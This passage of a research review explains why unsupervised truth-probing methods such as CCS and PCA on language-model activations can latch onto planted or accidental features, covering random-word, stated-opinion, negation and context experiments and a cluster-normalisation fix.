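Someone who always picked the sadder choice would get two of these four questions right. Questions where neither choice is particularly sad, such as whether pressing the gas pedal makes a car accelerate or its door open, lay close to zero. Schouten and Bloem identified sentiment by reading examples and did not measure how well the direction predicts it, but the pattern is clear.

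The second eigenvector predicted the right answer with 70% accuracy, slightly better than the best CCS run. PCA on the differences gave nearly the same result, with 54% accuracy for the top principal component and 71% for the second. The model represented something close to the right answer, but the pairs also contained a more prominent feature that satisfied negation consistency.

Nobody added sentiment to COPA on purpose. It has the form the theorems describe, because which choice is sadder is a property of the question, and combining that property with the answer word gives the sentiment of the chosen answer. Sentiment is not a truth-like feature in Burns's sense, because it doesn't represent anyone's view of what is true. A list of candidates would therefore have to include features like sentiment as well as beliefs.

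The eigenvalues show that COPA has two candidates, but they don't show which one is truth. Schouten and Bloem needed examples to recognise sentiment and labels to measure the 70%. Canavan and colleagues tried to avoid the choice by combining 128 or 256 random probes or principal components, hoping that truth would be among the features these contained. One version adds each probe to the combination, reversing its sign if it disagrees with the current combination on at least half of the training examples. Another sets the weights according to how well each probe does on labelled comparisons of numbers.

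On a set of political statements, combinations of principal components produced labels that matched factual correctness better than political leaning. The only other methods tested that did so were given the right answers. On a set of online comments, where the prompt asked about sexual explicitness, the combinations' labels matched toxicity about as well as sexual explicitness, or better.

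## Experiments in which the search finds a planted feature

A feature that experimenters add to the text is easier to measure than one they recognise by reading examples, such as sentiment in COPA. Farquhar and colleagues inserted distractors into the questions and checked whether the probes' answers matched the distractor or the right answer.

The experiments used three language models. Chinchilla-70B was trained only to predict text. T5-11B is an 11-billion-parameter model used in the original CCS experiments, and T5-FLAN-XXL is a version of it further trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The questions came from film reviews, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and DBpedia (encyclopedia entries with 14 topics).

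Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds, so the 50 CCS probes differ only in their starting weights. They again used logistic regression as the ceiling, but they report its accuracy on the training data, which overstates how well it would do on new questions.

### A random word

The default prompt gives a film review and ends with "the sentiment of this example is positive" in one text of the pair and "negative" in the other. Farquhar and colleagues modified the prompt by adding a word after the answer. They added "Banana" to both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" to both texts for the other half, so the word carries no information about the review.

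On Chinchilla, all the unsupervised methods classified sentiment well with the default prompt. With the added words, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%. Farquhar and colleagues then measured how well the same answers separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews. PCA and k-means scored highly, and a substantial number of the 50 CCS probes scored 100%.

A plot of the top three principal components showed a clear split between the two words and a less prominent one between positive and negative reviews. The model still represented the sentiment of the reviews, but the methods mostly found the difference between the words.

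CCS was less predictable than PCA. Some of its probes separated the words perfectly, while others were near chance. In a podcast interview with Vikrant Varma, who co-wrote the paper, Filan (2024) noted that some probes seemed to follow neither the word nor the sentiment. Varma didn't know what those probes had found, although the team had looked at how such probes sorted the examples. Varma thinks the loss has many local minima, meaning solutions that no small change can improve, and that the starting weights determine which one a probe reaches.

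Burns and colleagues would have kept only the probe with the lowest loss out of ten, whereas Farquhar and colleagues reported all 50. Varma recalled that the probes with lower loss were the ones that followed the word, so reporting all 50 probably made CCS look better in this experiment than it would in normal use. If 30% of starting points lead to the word and those probes have the lowest loss, then keeping the lowest-loss probe from ten runs would return a "Banana" detector 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰).

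On BoolQ, Chinchilla's results followed roughly the same pattern as on film reviews, although accuracy was not high even with the default prompt. On DBpedia, the right answer remained the most prominent feature and the planted word came second. PCA and k-means therefore did well, while CCS sometimes found the right answer and sometimes the word. T5-11B behaved like Chinchilla on film reviews and BoolQ, but with lower accuracy. On DBpedia, its unsupervised probes were all near chance, although logistic regression could solve the task.

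The effect was weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL, but CCS still found the word "Banana" from some starting points. Varma expects the effect to be weaker in instruction-tuned models generally. If a model is trained only on internet text, its training data may include passages where a stray word appears and then keeps repeating, so "Banana" could drastically change the model's predictions. Instruction tuning suppresses some of this behaviour.

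The effect doesn't depend on these particular words or models. In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment with other random words on Mistral-7B. CCS averaged 53% accuracy on sentiment and the top principal component 51%, compared with 94% for logistic regression. They found comparable results on five other models and proposed a different normalisation to remove such distractors.

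### How a probe can detect a word that both texts contain

Both texts of a pair contain the word, so a probe with consistent outputs can't be detecting the word alone. Sam Marks, who developed truth probes with Tegmark, raised this puzzle on the Alignment Forum. Rohin Shah, one of the paper's authors, answered that the probe detects the exclusive-or of the word and the answer, as in the theorems.

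Marks was still puzzled, because subtracting the group means should remove any information about the answer that a linear probe could detect. Shah replied that the subtraction removes this information but leaves the exclusive-or, which the model encodes along a separate direction.

The four possible endings pair "positive" or "negative" with "Banana" or "Shed". Suppose one activation is 1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and another is 1 for "positive" and −1 for "negative". A third activation combines them. It is 1 for "positive" with "Banana" and for "negative" with "Shed", and −1 otherwise, so it represents the exclusive-or of "the word is Banana" and "the answer is negative".

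| End of the text | Word | Answer | Combination | Answer after subtracting the group mean | Combination after subtracting the group mean | Probe output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| positive. Banana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |
| negative. Banana | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |
| positive. Shed | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0.05 |
| negative. Shed | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.95 |

The answer activation has a mean of 1 among the "positive" texts and −1 among the "negative" ones, so subtracting each group's mean sets the activation to zero everywhere. The combination has a mean of zero in both groups, so the subtraction doesn't change it.

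The last column shows a probe with a weight of 3 on the combination and no other weights. Its outputs sum to one on both pairs, and its loss is about 0.002. The induced classifier labels every "Banana" review positive and every "Shed" review negative, regardless of content. If the weight of 3 were on the word instead, the probe would output 0.95 on both "Banana" texts, and its consistency loss would be about 0.8.

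The model doesn't actually need a separate direction for the combination. It is enough that the answer changes the activations by a different amount after "Banana" than after "Shed". Let d_B be the difference that the answer makes in a "Banana" pair and d_S the difference it makes in a "Shed" pair. Subtracting the group means removes the average of the two from every pair, which leaves

½(d_B − d_S) for "Banana" pairs and −½(d_B − d_S) for "Shed" pairs

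Laurito and colleagues derive the same remainder for a model that does have separate directions for such combinations. The remainder is zero only if the answer has exactly the same effect after both words.

For example, suppose a single activation represents the answer, but more weakly after "Banana". In a "Banana" pair, it is 1.5 for the "positive" text and −1.5 for the "negative" text. In a "Shed" pair, it is 2.5 and −2.5. The group means are therefore 2 and −2, and subtracting them leaves −0.5 and 0.5 for the "Banana" pair and 0.5 and −0.5 for the "Shed" pair. The activation now separates the two words perfectly, and each pair's texts have exactly opposite values. No single threshold on the original activation could have separated the words this way. The subtraction makes it possible because it shifts the "positive" and "negative" texts by different amounts.

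Varma gave Filan a similar explanation, that the model "entangles" the word with the answer by doing computations that depend on both. This seems especially likely here because CCS reads the activations at the last token, which now belongs to the random word. Any information about the answer has to reach those activations through computations at "Banana" or "Shed", and there is little reason to expect those computations to give exactly the same result for both words.

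### The evidence for the exclusive-or

The successful probes are evidence that the combination was available after the subtraction. A linear probe's induced classifier depends only on the difference between a pair's two activation vectors, so these differences must have separated "Banana" from "Shed".

The paper does not show that Chinchilla had a separate direction for the combination before the subtraction. Shah said PCA plots supported this, but they weren't in the paper, and Shah didn't remember whether they came from the "Banana" experiment or another one. The published plot distinguishes texts by random word and by the review's sentiment, but not by the appended answer.

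Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, reports that Shah was right that models represent the exclusive-or of two features even when they have no obvious use for it. Marks had doubted this and ran the experiments to prove Shah wrong. They used Llama-2-13B and statements about which country a city is in. Half of the statements contained "not", and each one began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes detected the exclusive-or of the name and the negation with perfect or nearly perfect accuracy on new statements.

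In another test, Marks subtracted the mean from the affirmed and negated statements separately, much as CCS does with its two groups. A linear probe could no longer detect the negation but could still detect the exclusive-or. Marks also tried random text followed by "true" or "false" and then "banana" or "shed", and could again detect the exclusive-or.

Not every large network has these combinations. When Marks shuffled the model's weights, which destroyed what it had learned, probes could still detect the names and negations, but not their exclusive-or. Their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than the 75% a probe can get by detecting "at least one of the two", which matches it in three of the four cases. Filan had asked Varma whether an untrained network would produce a "Banana" probe, and Varma found it plausible but hadn't checked. Marks's result suggests that training matters,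 although it comes from a different model and applies to the separate direction, which CCS may not need.

Attempts on other models were less successful. One commenter on Marks's post ran a similar test on product reviews with an unnamed model, and found that probes were over 90% accurate on each feature alone but at most 75% accurate on the combination. Another found that probes on Pythia-70m, a very small model, exceeded 75% accuracy only in the last layer and only at one point in training.

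Even where the combination exists, it is usually not prominent. In Marks's data, the negation corresponded to the first principal component and the name to the third, but their exclusive-or was visible only from the sixth onwards. CCS makes the combination more prominent because centring the two groups removes the answer word and comparing the texts within a pair cancels the planted word. Shah guessed that without the centring, CCS would have found the answer word in nearly all the experiments.

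### A stated opinion

"Banana" has nothing to do with film reviews, so Farquhar and colleagues next tried a more natural distractor. The new prompt describes Alice as an expert on the sentiment of reviews whose answers everyone agrees with and copies. The review is followed by "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative", chosen at random. The prompt then continues with "What do you think?" and ends with "I think it is" and one of the two answers.

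On Chinchilla, the unsupervised methods' answers accurately matched Alice's opinion and no longer matched the review's sentiment. CCS's results did not split into two groups this time, so they depended much less on the starting weights. The activations formed two main clusters by Alice's opinion, each with smaller groups by the review's actual sentiment. Every tested layer of Chinchilla had the same problem, and the other data sets and T5-11B mostly showed a similar pattern.

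The effect was again weaker in T5-FLAN-XXL. A single statement of Alice's opinion was not enough to show it, so Farquhar and colleagues used five, one of which said that Alice was sure the reader would agree. They also varied the number of statements from zero to seven. One was enough for Chinchilla and T5-11B, but with T5-FLAN-XXL it took several before the probes mostly tracked Alice's opinion. Even with five, its CCS results were more divided than those of the other models. Since T5-FLAN-XXL began as T5-11B, the comparison is fairly good evidence that instruction tuning makes the right answer more prominent relative to someone's opinion, though the tuning doesn't remove the opinion from the activations.

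Laurito and colleagues replicated the effect of Alice's opinion less strongly than the effect of random words. On Mistral-7B, CCS averaged 56% on sentiment, but few probes followed Alice's opinion, and most were near chance. The top principal component still scored 68%. In their other models, Alice's opinion often pulled the probes away from sentiment, though less than Farquhar and colleagues had reported.

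It is also unclear what the probes that matched Alice's opinion had detected. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the feature may only be whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" match:

| Alice's word | Answer | Do the words match? | Does the answer agree with Alice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | yes | yes |
| positive | negative | no | no |
| negative | positive | no | no |
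| negative | negative | yes | yes |

The last two columns are identical, so this experiment cannot distinguish a representation of Alice's belief from a simple comparison of words. A prompt in which Alice thinks the review is "not positive" could distinguish them, because the answer "positive" would match Alice's word but contradict her opinion.

Varma also suggested in the interview with Filan that the probe may only have learned which word the model was about to predict, because the prompt encourages the model to agree with Alice. Laurito and colleagues' zero-shot results give this some support for Mistral-7B, whose accuracy fell from 68% to 59% when they added Alice's opinion. But Phi-3's accuracy barely changed, from 93% to 92%, so the opinion doesn't always determine a model's output.

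Any of these explanations is bad for CCS, which is supposed to recover the right answer when the model's output is misleading. But the experiment doesn't prove the more worrying claim that CCS finds the beliefs of simulated characters.

The prompt also makes the right answer debatable. If everyone copies Alice, then someone who says "I think it is positive" after Alice has called the review positive is honestly reporting their own view. A probe that detected whether this sentence was true of the speaker would agree with Alice every time. That doesn't help a user who wants to know about the review, but it means the probe may have tracked the truth of a different claim rather than something unrelated to truth.

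### A bias that the text only describes

In the first two experiments, each question contained one of two fixed phrases, which a model could detect without understanding much. Farquhar and colleagues therefore designed a third experiment in which Alice has not yet given an opinion on the question being tested. The prompt shows three examples that Alice has already answered, and the task is then to choose between two topics for a DBpedia entry.

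In the default prompt, Alice gets all three right. In the modified prompt, Alice is an anti-capitalist who wants to avoid saying "company", and so answers wrongly whenever the topic is a company. The text about Alice is the same for every question. To follow the bias on a new entry, a model has to recognise that the entry is about a company and work out that Alice would pick the other choice.

Half of the test entries were about companies and half about the other 13 topics. A probe that matches Alice's opinions would be right on the other topics and wrong on companies, so its overall accuracy would be about 50%. That figure wouldn't show which end of the probe's direction meant "true", so Farquhar and colleagues chose the end using only the other topics. On companies, a probe that matches Alice's opinions should then score near 0%, while one whose answers there are random should score near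 50%.

On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes followed Alice's bias on companies, though CCS did relatively well on the other topics. PCA and k-means were mostly unaffected by the bias and remained accurate on companies. This is one of the few experiments in which CCS did clearly worse than PCA. In a plot of the activations, the texts formed four clusters that could be divided by either the right choice or Alice's choice. CCS may have done worse because it can settle on either division, depending on its starting weights, while PCA takes the direction with the most variance.

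T5-FLAN-XXL was accurate throughout. Farquhar and colleagues suspect that repeating the bias would have changed this, as it did with the stated opinion, but they didn't test it. On T5-11B, CCS scored about 60% on the other topics and much higher on companies, with the default prompt as well as the modified one. They think the probe had mostly learned whether an entry was about a company. That would answer every question about a company, but on the other topics it would help only when "company" was the wrong choice on offer, which happens about once in 13 questions. Guessing on the rest would give 1/13 + 12/13 × ½, or 54%, which is close to the observed score.

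Laurito and colleagues could not replicate the main result on any of three models. On Mistral-7B, most CCS probes were highly accurate in every setting, and none came close to 0% on companies. Meanwhile, the model's own zero-shot answers did follow Alice:

| Model | Zero-shot accuracy on companies, unbiased prompt | Zero-shot accuracy on companies, biased prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 96% | 39% |
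| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 17% |
| Phi-2 | 98% | 39% |

This is also one of the better results for CCS, although Laurito and colleagues present it as a failed replication. The prompt led the models to give wrong answers, but the probes still recovered the right ones, as Burns and colleagues had hoped. The earlier experiment with misleading prefixes gave much weaker evidence that probes can do this.

Laurito and colleagues think the difference is most likely due to size, because Mistral-7B has a tenth of Chinchilla's parameters and may not represent Alice's bias as clearly. If so, the problem would get worse as models improve. But the two models also differ in their training, and nobody has compared several sizes of the same model on this task.

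As in the previous experiment, the wording allows another interpretation. The texts end with Alice saying "Choice 1" or "Choice 2". Given the examples, it is accurate to predict that Alice will pick the wrong choice when the text is about a company. The CCS probes that followed the bias may have distinguished correct from incorrect statements about what Alice says, while the others distinguished correct from incorrect topics.

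In their forum post, Farquhar and colleagues also report trying and failing to show that CCS would find the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance. They wrote statements that implied the stance, but got many inconsistent probes with low accuracy. Most of the team still put the probability that CCS can find the beliefs of others at 90–95%, and one member put it at 75%. Because the clean results come from only some of the prompts the team tried, they show that CCS can find a planted feature, but not how often it would.

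### Whether real data contain such features

Farquhar and colleagues agree that a feature as drastic as "Banana" added to the questions is unlikely in a real data set, but they argue that researchers don't always know which regularities their data contain. For example, every question might begin with either "What" or "Why". If the answer has a slightly different effect on the activations after each of these words, subtracting the group means leaves the same kind of remainder as with "Banana" and "Shed".

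Features that nobody planted have misled these methods. Sentiment was the most prominent feature in COPA, and the T5-11B probes seem to have learned "company or not" even with the default prompt, although the experimenters had made companies unusually common. Political leaning also misled most methods on the political statements that Canavan and colleagues used. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports a related problem with data sets for training truth probes, in which true statements also tend to be the more likely text.

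But most regularities are probably harmless, because they also have to be prominent. Canavan and colleagues tested this with Llama 3.1 8B on school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. They added one of three features to a randomly chosen solution:

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement with the solution's answer | a drop of more than 10 percentage points |
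| Extra or altered punctuation | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | within 2 points |

These figures cover most of the methods they tested, which included prompting and probes trained on easier questions as well as CCS and PCA. A regularity like "What" or "Why" seems closer to punctuation than to a professor's opinion, so the random-word experiment may exaggerate the danger from superficial patterns. The experiment with Alice's stated opinion is a better guide to what could go wrong in practice, because real documents often quote someone's view on the topic.

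Planting a feature in exactly half of the questions also maximises its variance. If "Banana" appears in only 5% of the questions and "Shed" in the rest, the variance of the combination after centring falls from 1 to 0.19, by the same calculation as for unbalanced answers. An accidental pattern would usually be less balanced, and so less likely to be more prominent than truth.

An accidental pattern prominent enough for the search to find is much harder to diagnose than a planted one. Farquhar and colleagues could identify the "Banana" probes because they knew which reviews contained the word and could score the probes' answers against it. For the probes that followed neither the word nor the sentiment, they had no known labels to score against, and they couldn't work out what the probes had found by reading the examples.

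## How the recovered direction changes with wording and context

In the experiments with planted words and opinions, Farquhar and colleagues deliberately tried to mislead the search. Ordinary changes to a statement's wording or to the sentences around it can also change which direction the search finds. Some of this sensitivity is desirable. Adding "not" to a statement normally reverses its truth, so it should also reverse a truth probe's output. An instruction to think carefully, or a remark after the answer, doesn't change the right answer and should barely change the output. Sentences before the statement are a harder case, because they may change what is true in the situation the text describes.

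### Three templates for the same questions

TruthfulQA is a set of difficult questions that tempt language models to repeat common misconceptions. Farquhar and colleagues gave each question a right or wrong answer at random and asked whether the answer was true or false. The two texts of a contrast pair ended in "True" and "False". They compared three templates:

- The *default* template contains only the question, the proposed answer and the request for a verdict.
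- The *literal* template starts with an instruction to interpret each question literally, to research each answer without falling for common myths, and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain.
- The *professor* template starts with a sentence in which a Professor Smith receives the same instruction.

They copied the instruction from the paper that introduced TruthfulQA, so that they would be testing a prompt people might naturally use.

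On Chinchilla, the probes were less accurate with the default template than with the other two, especially those found by PCA and k-means. True and false answers also formed clearer clusters with the longer templates. Differences between templates were less systematic on the other models. On T5-FLAN-XXL, k-means did clearly better with the professor template, while on T5-11B the methods mostly performed at chance.

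CCS requires a choice of prompt, and the theory behind it doesn't determine which prompt brings out the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues could tell that the longer templates worked better only because they had the correct answers. They also argue that if the methods were detecting knowledge, it shouldn't matter whether the prompt asks for a literal reading.

One reply to this last argument is that the instruction may change what the model computes. After a bare question, a popular myth may be a likely continuation, so working out the right answer would do little to help the model predict the text. A warning against myths makes the right answer more useful for that prediction. In the TruthfulQA experiments, the same instruction improved the answers that models wrote, which fits this explanation. A probe could then be detecting truth with every template, but its accuracy would be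 limited by how well the model had worked out the answer.

Probes trained with labels could help test the reply. If they also became more accurate on new questions with the longer templates, the model would probably be representing the answers more clearly. If only the unsupervised methods improved, the instruction would have made truth more prominent without adding information. Farquhar and colleagues report their logistic regression's accuracy on the training data, so that result can't distinguish these two cases.

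On this data set, scoring a probe by the better of its two labellings can also make a probe that detects popular belief look like a good truth probe. Such a probe might label many myths true and many corrections false, and reversing its answers would make those labels correct.

Even if the reply is right, users who can't check the answers would still have to find the prompt that makes the model work them out. Mixing several templates in the training data might avoid this choice, but Farquhar and colleagues saw no major effect when they tried it on film reviews, BoolQ and DBpedia. CCS's accuracy varied little across wordings in the original experiments, but those data sets weren't designed to set truth against popular belief.

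### A phrase after the answer

CCS reads the activations at the last token, which in the original experiments was always part of the answer. Roger tested adding text after the answer. On GPT-J, a full stop made no difference, but "That's right!" or "Mark for this question:" sometimes made CCS much less accurate at the last layer. The suffixes did much less harm when Roger read the activations eight layers earlier, where accuracy without a suffix was about the same as at the last layer. Suffixes did not affect accuracy on UnifiedQA's encoder at either depth.

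The suffix was the same for every question, so unlike "Banana" and "Shed", it gave CCS no new way to divide the questions. Roger tentatively suggests that GPT-J builds up abstract information in its middle layers and discards whatever doesn't help to predict the next token. Right after an answer, whether the answer is true affects what is likely to follow. After "Mark for this question:", the next token should be a mark, and the last layer may contain little information beyond what helps to predict it.

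However, logistic regression stayed accurate at the last layer even with the suffixes, so a linear probe could still recover the information that CCS no longer found. Roger recommends using intermediate layers for models like GPT-J.

Moving the reading position by one token can raise or lower CCS's accuracy. In Schouten and Bloem's experiments on Llama-2-7B, reading at the full stop instead of the answer word raised average accuracy from 71% to 85% on SNLI, a data set about descriptions of pictures, but lowered it from 59% to 48% on COPA. A full stop doesn't change whether an answer is right, so a method that found truth reliably would not depend on this choice.

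### Negated statements

Probes often fail to respond to negation as they should. Levinstein and Herrmann found that SAPLMA, among other probes, failed on negated statements after training on ordinary ones. In their experiments, CCS also sometimes learned features unrelated to truth.

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, reply that such failures depend more on the language model than on the probe. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements about six topics, such as cities and inventors, and tested them on negated versions of the same statements. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was over 0.5, the level of guessing. The number of successes rose with the capability of the model:

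| Model | Topics on which the probes carried over to negated statements |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B onwards, the four kinds of probe performed almost equally well, which supports the view that the choice of probe matters little. But the threshold is so low that a probe could pass it and still be nearly useless on negated statements. The experiment also doesn't show how well CCS would do, because all four probes were trained with labels.

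Bürger and colleagues suggest, more specifically, that truth shares a subspace with polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmative or negated. In their account, one direction separates true from false statements of both kinds. A second direction is polarity-sensitive, so its true and false ends swap places when the statement is negated.

We can write this as a formula. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let s be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. If g is the general truth direction and k the polarity-sensitive one, the activations, measured from their average, contain

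t·g + t·s·k

Schouten and Bloem's second direction tracked whether the statement would be true without the "not", which is given by the product t·s. For example, "Cats are not reptiles" is true and negated, so t·s is −1, meaning that "Cats are reptiles" is false.

On affirmative statements s is always 1, so the formula reduces to t·(g + k). A probe trained only on them has no way to tell the two directions apart and may use g + k as its weights. On negated statements the activations are t·(g − k), and the probe's weighted sum is

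(g + k)·t(g − k) = t(|g|² − |k|²)

where |g| and |k| are the lengths of the two directions. The sum has the right sign if g is longer than k. If k is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. For instance, with lengths 1 and 2, the sum is −3 for every true negated statement and 3 for every false one.

In this simplified model, training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements solves the problem, because the k terms cancel when we take the difference between the average true and average false statements. Polarity-aware variants of CCS also use negated statements.

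Bao and colleagues propose that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general truth direction become more similar in more capable models. In the formula, this would mean that k becomes shorter relative to g. Yet even a weak model may have a usable g. Schouten and Bloem found one in Llama-2-7B when they replicated Bürger and colleagues' result with affirmative and negated statements about cities, while Bao and colleagues' probes failed on all six topics in the same model. The studies used different layers, 16 and 12, which may explain part of the difference, but the training data probably matter as well as the model.

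*How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence about the model. The study had six open-weight models complete prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a". Given two possible answers, the models preferred the right one on only 45–58% of the negated prompts, compared with more than 90% of the prompts without a negation. But adding the negation shifted their preference towards the right answer at least 95% of the time.

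Zhou and colleagues traced many of the errors to attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Some attention modules in the later layers favoured words associated with the negated term, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian". When they largely disabled attention at the last token from a middle or late layer onwards, accuracy on negated prompts rose to 64–69%. They needed labels to choose the best layer to start from. The task was predicting a word rather than judging a statement, but the result is another reason to expect probes on the last layers to miss information available earlier.

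### What a preceding sentence should change

Whether a probe should respond to a preceding sentence depends on what the probe is meant to measure. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of belief that a probe might detect. For example, the premise might be "December is during the winter for New York" and the hypothesis "In New York, days are shortest in December".

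- A *prior belief* is independent of the context, so the premise should have no effect.
- A *conditional belief* takes the context at its word. If the text calls the premise correct, the hypothesis should become more probable, and if the text calls it incorrect, the hypothesis should not.
- A *marginal belief* uses the model's own judgment of the premise. Mentioning the premise may have an effect, but it shouldn't matter whether the text calls it correct or incorrect.

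Finding out what a model believes despite a misleading text requires a prior or marginal belief, while checking whether a claim follows from a document requires a conditional one. Random characters or an unrelated sentence should not change any of these three beliefs.

Schouten and colleagues compared four kinds of premise: a premise the text called correct, the same premise called incorrect, an unrelated sentence, and a premise with its letters replaced by random characters. The hypotheses came from school science questions and from SNLI. They tested two sizes of Llama-2, and OLMo 7B both with and without instruction tuning.

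They compared CCS with logistic regression and with mass-mean probing, which uses labels to find the difference-of-means direction. They also introduced contrast-consistent reflection (CCR), a variant of CCS that searches for a direction along which the two texts of a pair are mirror images. CCS did not converge reliably on their data, and its direction varied considerably from layer to layer.

The measure of unwanted sensitivity is the effect of an irrelevant premise divided by the effect of the relevant one. For example, if the probability of a hypothesis is 0.5 with no premise, 0.8 after the relevant premise and 0.65 after random characters, the ratio is 0.15/0.3 = 0.5. The table shows results for the science questions on Llama-2-7B, at each probe's most accurate layer. Without a premise, the average probability was about 0.5 in every case.

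| Method | Premises in training | Accuracy with relevant premise | Probability if premise supports hypothesis | Probability if premise contradicts it | Ratio for corrupted premise | Ratio for unrelated premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCS | no | 71% | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| CCR | no | 63% | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.04 | 1.22 |
| Logistic regression | no | 93% | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Mass-mean | no | 89% | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
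| CCR | yes | 87% | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Logistic regression | yes | 96% | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Mass-mean | yes | 89% | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.61 |

Relevant premises moved the probabilities in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises, so those probes weren't measuring prior beliefs. Schouten and colleagues found no layer where a probe was both unaffected by the premises and more accurate than chance, so the models they tested may not represent context-free beliefs separately.

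The probes were also sensitive to irrelevant text. For most of the probes trained without premises, random characters had about as large an effect as a relevant sentence. This may be partly because their training data had no text before the hypothesis. Training with premises lowered the ratio of the irrelevant text's effect to the relevant text's, but only to between 0.5 and 0.7. Llama-2-13B was not consistently better than the smaller model.

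The response to premises that the text calls incorrect is harder to judge. On the science questions, a supporting premise labeled incorrect still raised the average probability of the hypothesis from 0.50 to 0.60 for logistic regression trained with premises. This may be reasonable, because the premises are facts the model could have learned, and the denial should not affect a model that relies on what it has learned.

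That defence doesn't work for SNLI, where the premises describe pictures that the model can't see. A logistic regression probe trained without premises gave hypotheses such as "The children are wet" an average probability of 0.50 alone and 0.67 after a supporting description. When the text called the description incorrect, the average rose to 0.75. Neither a conditional nor a marginal belief would behave this way. Schouten and colleagues suspect that the probe had partly learned patterns in the wording of SNLI's hypotheses. Many of the labels can be guessed from these patterns without reading the premise.

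In the later layers of OLMo, instruction tuning made the probes much more sensitive to whether the text called a premise correct or incorrect. A tuned model may be more likely to represent statements in the text as true. This would help it answer questions about a document, but would make it harder to find out whether the model represents the document as wrong.

Schouten and colleagues tested whether the model uses these directions by changing the activations of the premises in layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B. Moving a premise towards "false" lowered the probability of the hypotheses it supported by up to about 10 percentage points and raised the probability of those it contradicted. Some of the desirable sensitivity therefore comes from the model's own reasoning about the premise. The effect was smaller for the direction found by logistic regression than for those found by CCR and mass-mean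 probing, although logistic regression was the most accurate probe.

### How far context turns the direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how much context changes the direction. They prompted models to support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage, and subtracted the activations for the false response from those for the true one. They then computed the angle between the vector obtained with the passage and the one obtained without it. In all four models tested, the two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and became much more similar in the middle layers, but never identical. In the later layers, the angle stayed level or grew again.

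Passages that contradicted what the model had learned had a particularly large effect. In the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, they turned the vector 13 to 22 degrees further than various kinds of random text did. Passages that agreed with what the model had learned turned it between 10 degrees less and about 2 degrees more than random text did.

These angles measure how context changes the contrast between supporting and refuting a statement, whichever response is true, so they don't necessarily describe truth. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" for a statement would reverse both of its vectors and leave the angle between them unchanged. A large angle also doesn't show whether the change is desirable, since a model should respond to a contradictory passage if its task is to answer from that passage.

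The influence of unrelated sentences may come from how models learn about truth. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* describes a small artificial model that develops a truth direction because true statements tend to appear alongside other true statements, and false ones alongside false ones, so tracking truth helps the model predict the rest of the text. If large models learn in a similar way, a false sentence on any subject would be evidence that the next statement is false too.

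Bao and colleagues' results count against a strong version of this explanation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B exam questions preceded by five worked examples, and tested probes trained on simple factual statements. Accuracy was generally higher with the examples than without them. But the probes performed almost equally well whether all five examples were correct or the last three were wrong, so they were mostly detecting whether the final answer was right.

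## Adding stronger conditions than negation

Negation consistency constrains one contrast pair at a time. Later methods also compare different pairs, such as those from questions with similar activations, paraphrases of one question, or a statement and its negated form. Each method can exclude some of the false features that satisfy the original objective.

### Normalising within clusters

In the random-word experiment, subtracting the group means left a remainder that separated "Banana" reviews from "Shed" reviews. Laurito and colleagues remove this remainder by computing separate means for different kinds of pairs. Their method, cluster normalisation, has four steps:

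1. Average the two activation vectors of each contrast pair.
2. Group these averages with HDBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself.
3. Within each cluster, normalise the "positive" texts using their own mean and standard deviation, and do the same for the "negative" texts.
4. Train CCS or PCA as usual.

Averaging each pair's activations before clustering is meant to keep truth from influencing the clusters. An activation that is 1 for the true text and −1 for the false one averages to zero in every pair. "Banana" appears in both texts, so an activation that represents it does not average to zero.

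In the earlier example, the answer activation was 1.5 and −1.5 in "Banana" pairs and 2.5 and −2.5 in "Shed" pairs. If the clusters match the words, these values are the group means within each cluster, so subtracting the means leaves nothing that could reveal the word.

On Mistral-7B, this greatly improved the accuracy of CCS on the review's sentiment:

| Distractor | Method | Original normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Logistic regression |
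|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | Top principal component | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's opinion | Top principal component | 68% | 69% | 85% |

Laurito and colleagues used the clusters only in training and applied the original normalisation to the test questions, so the direction each probe learned had to work without the clusters. The method also improved probes on most of their other models, but it made probes on Phi-2 worse in the experiment with Alice's opinion.

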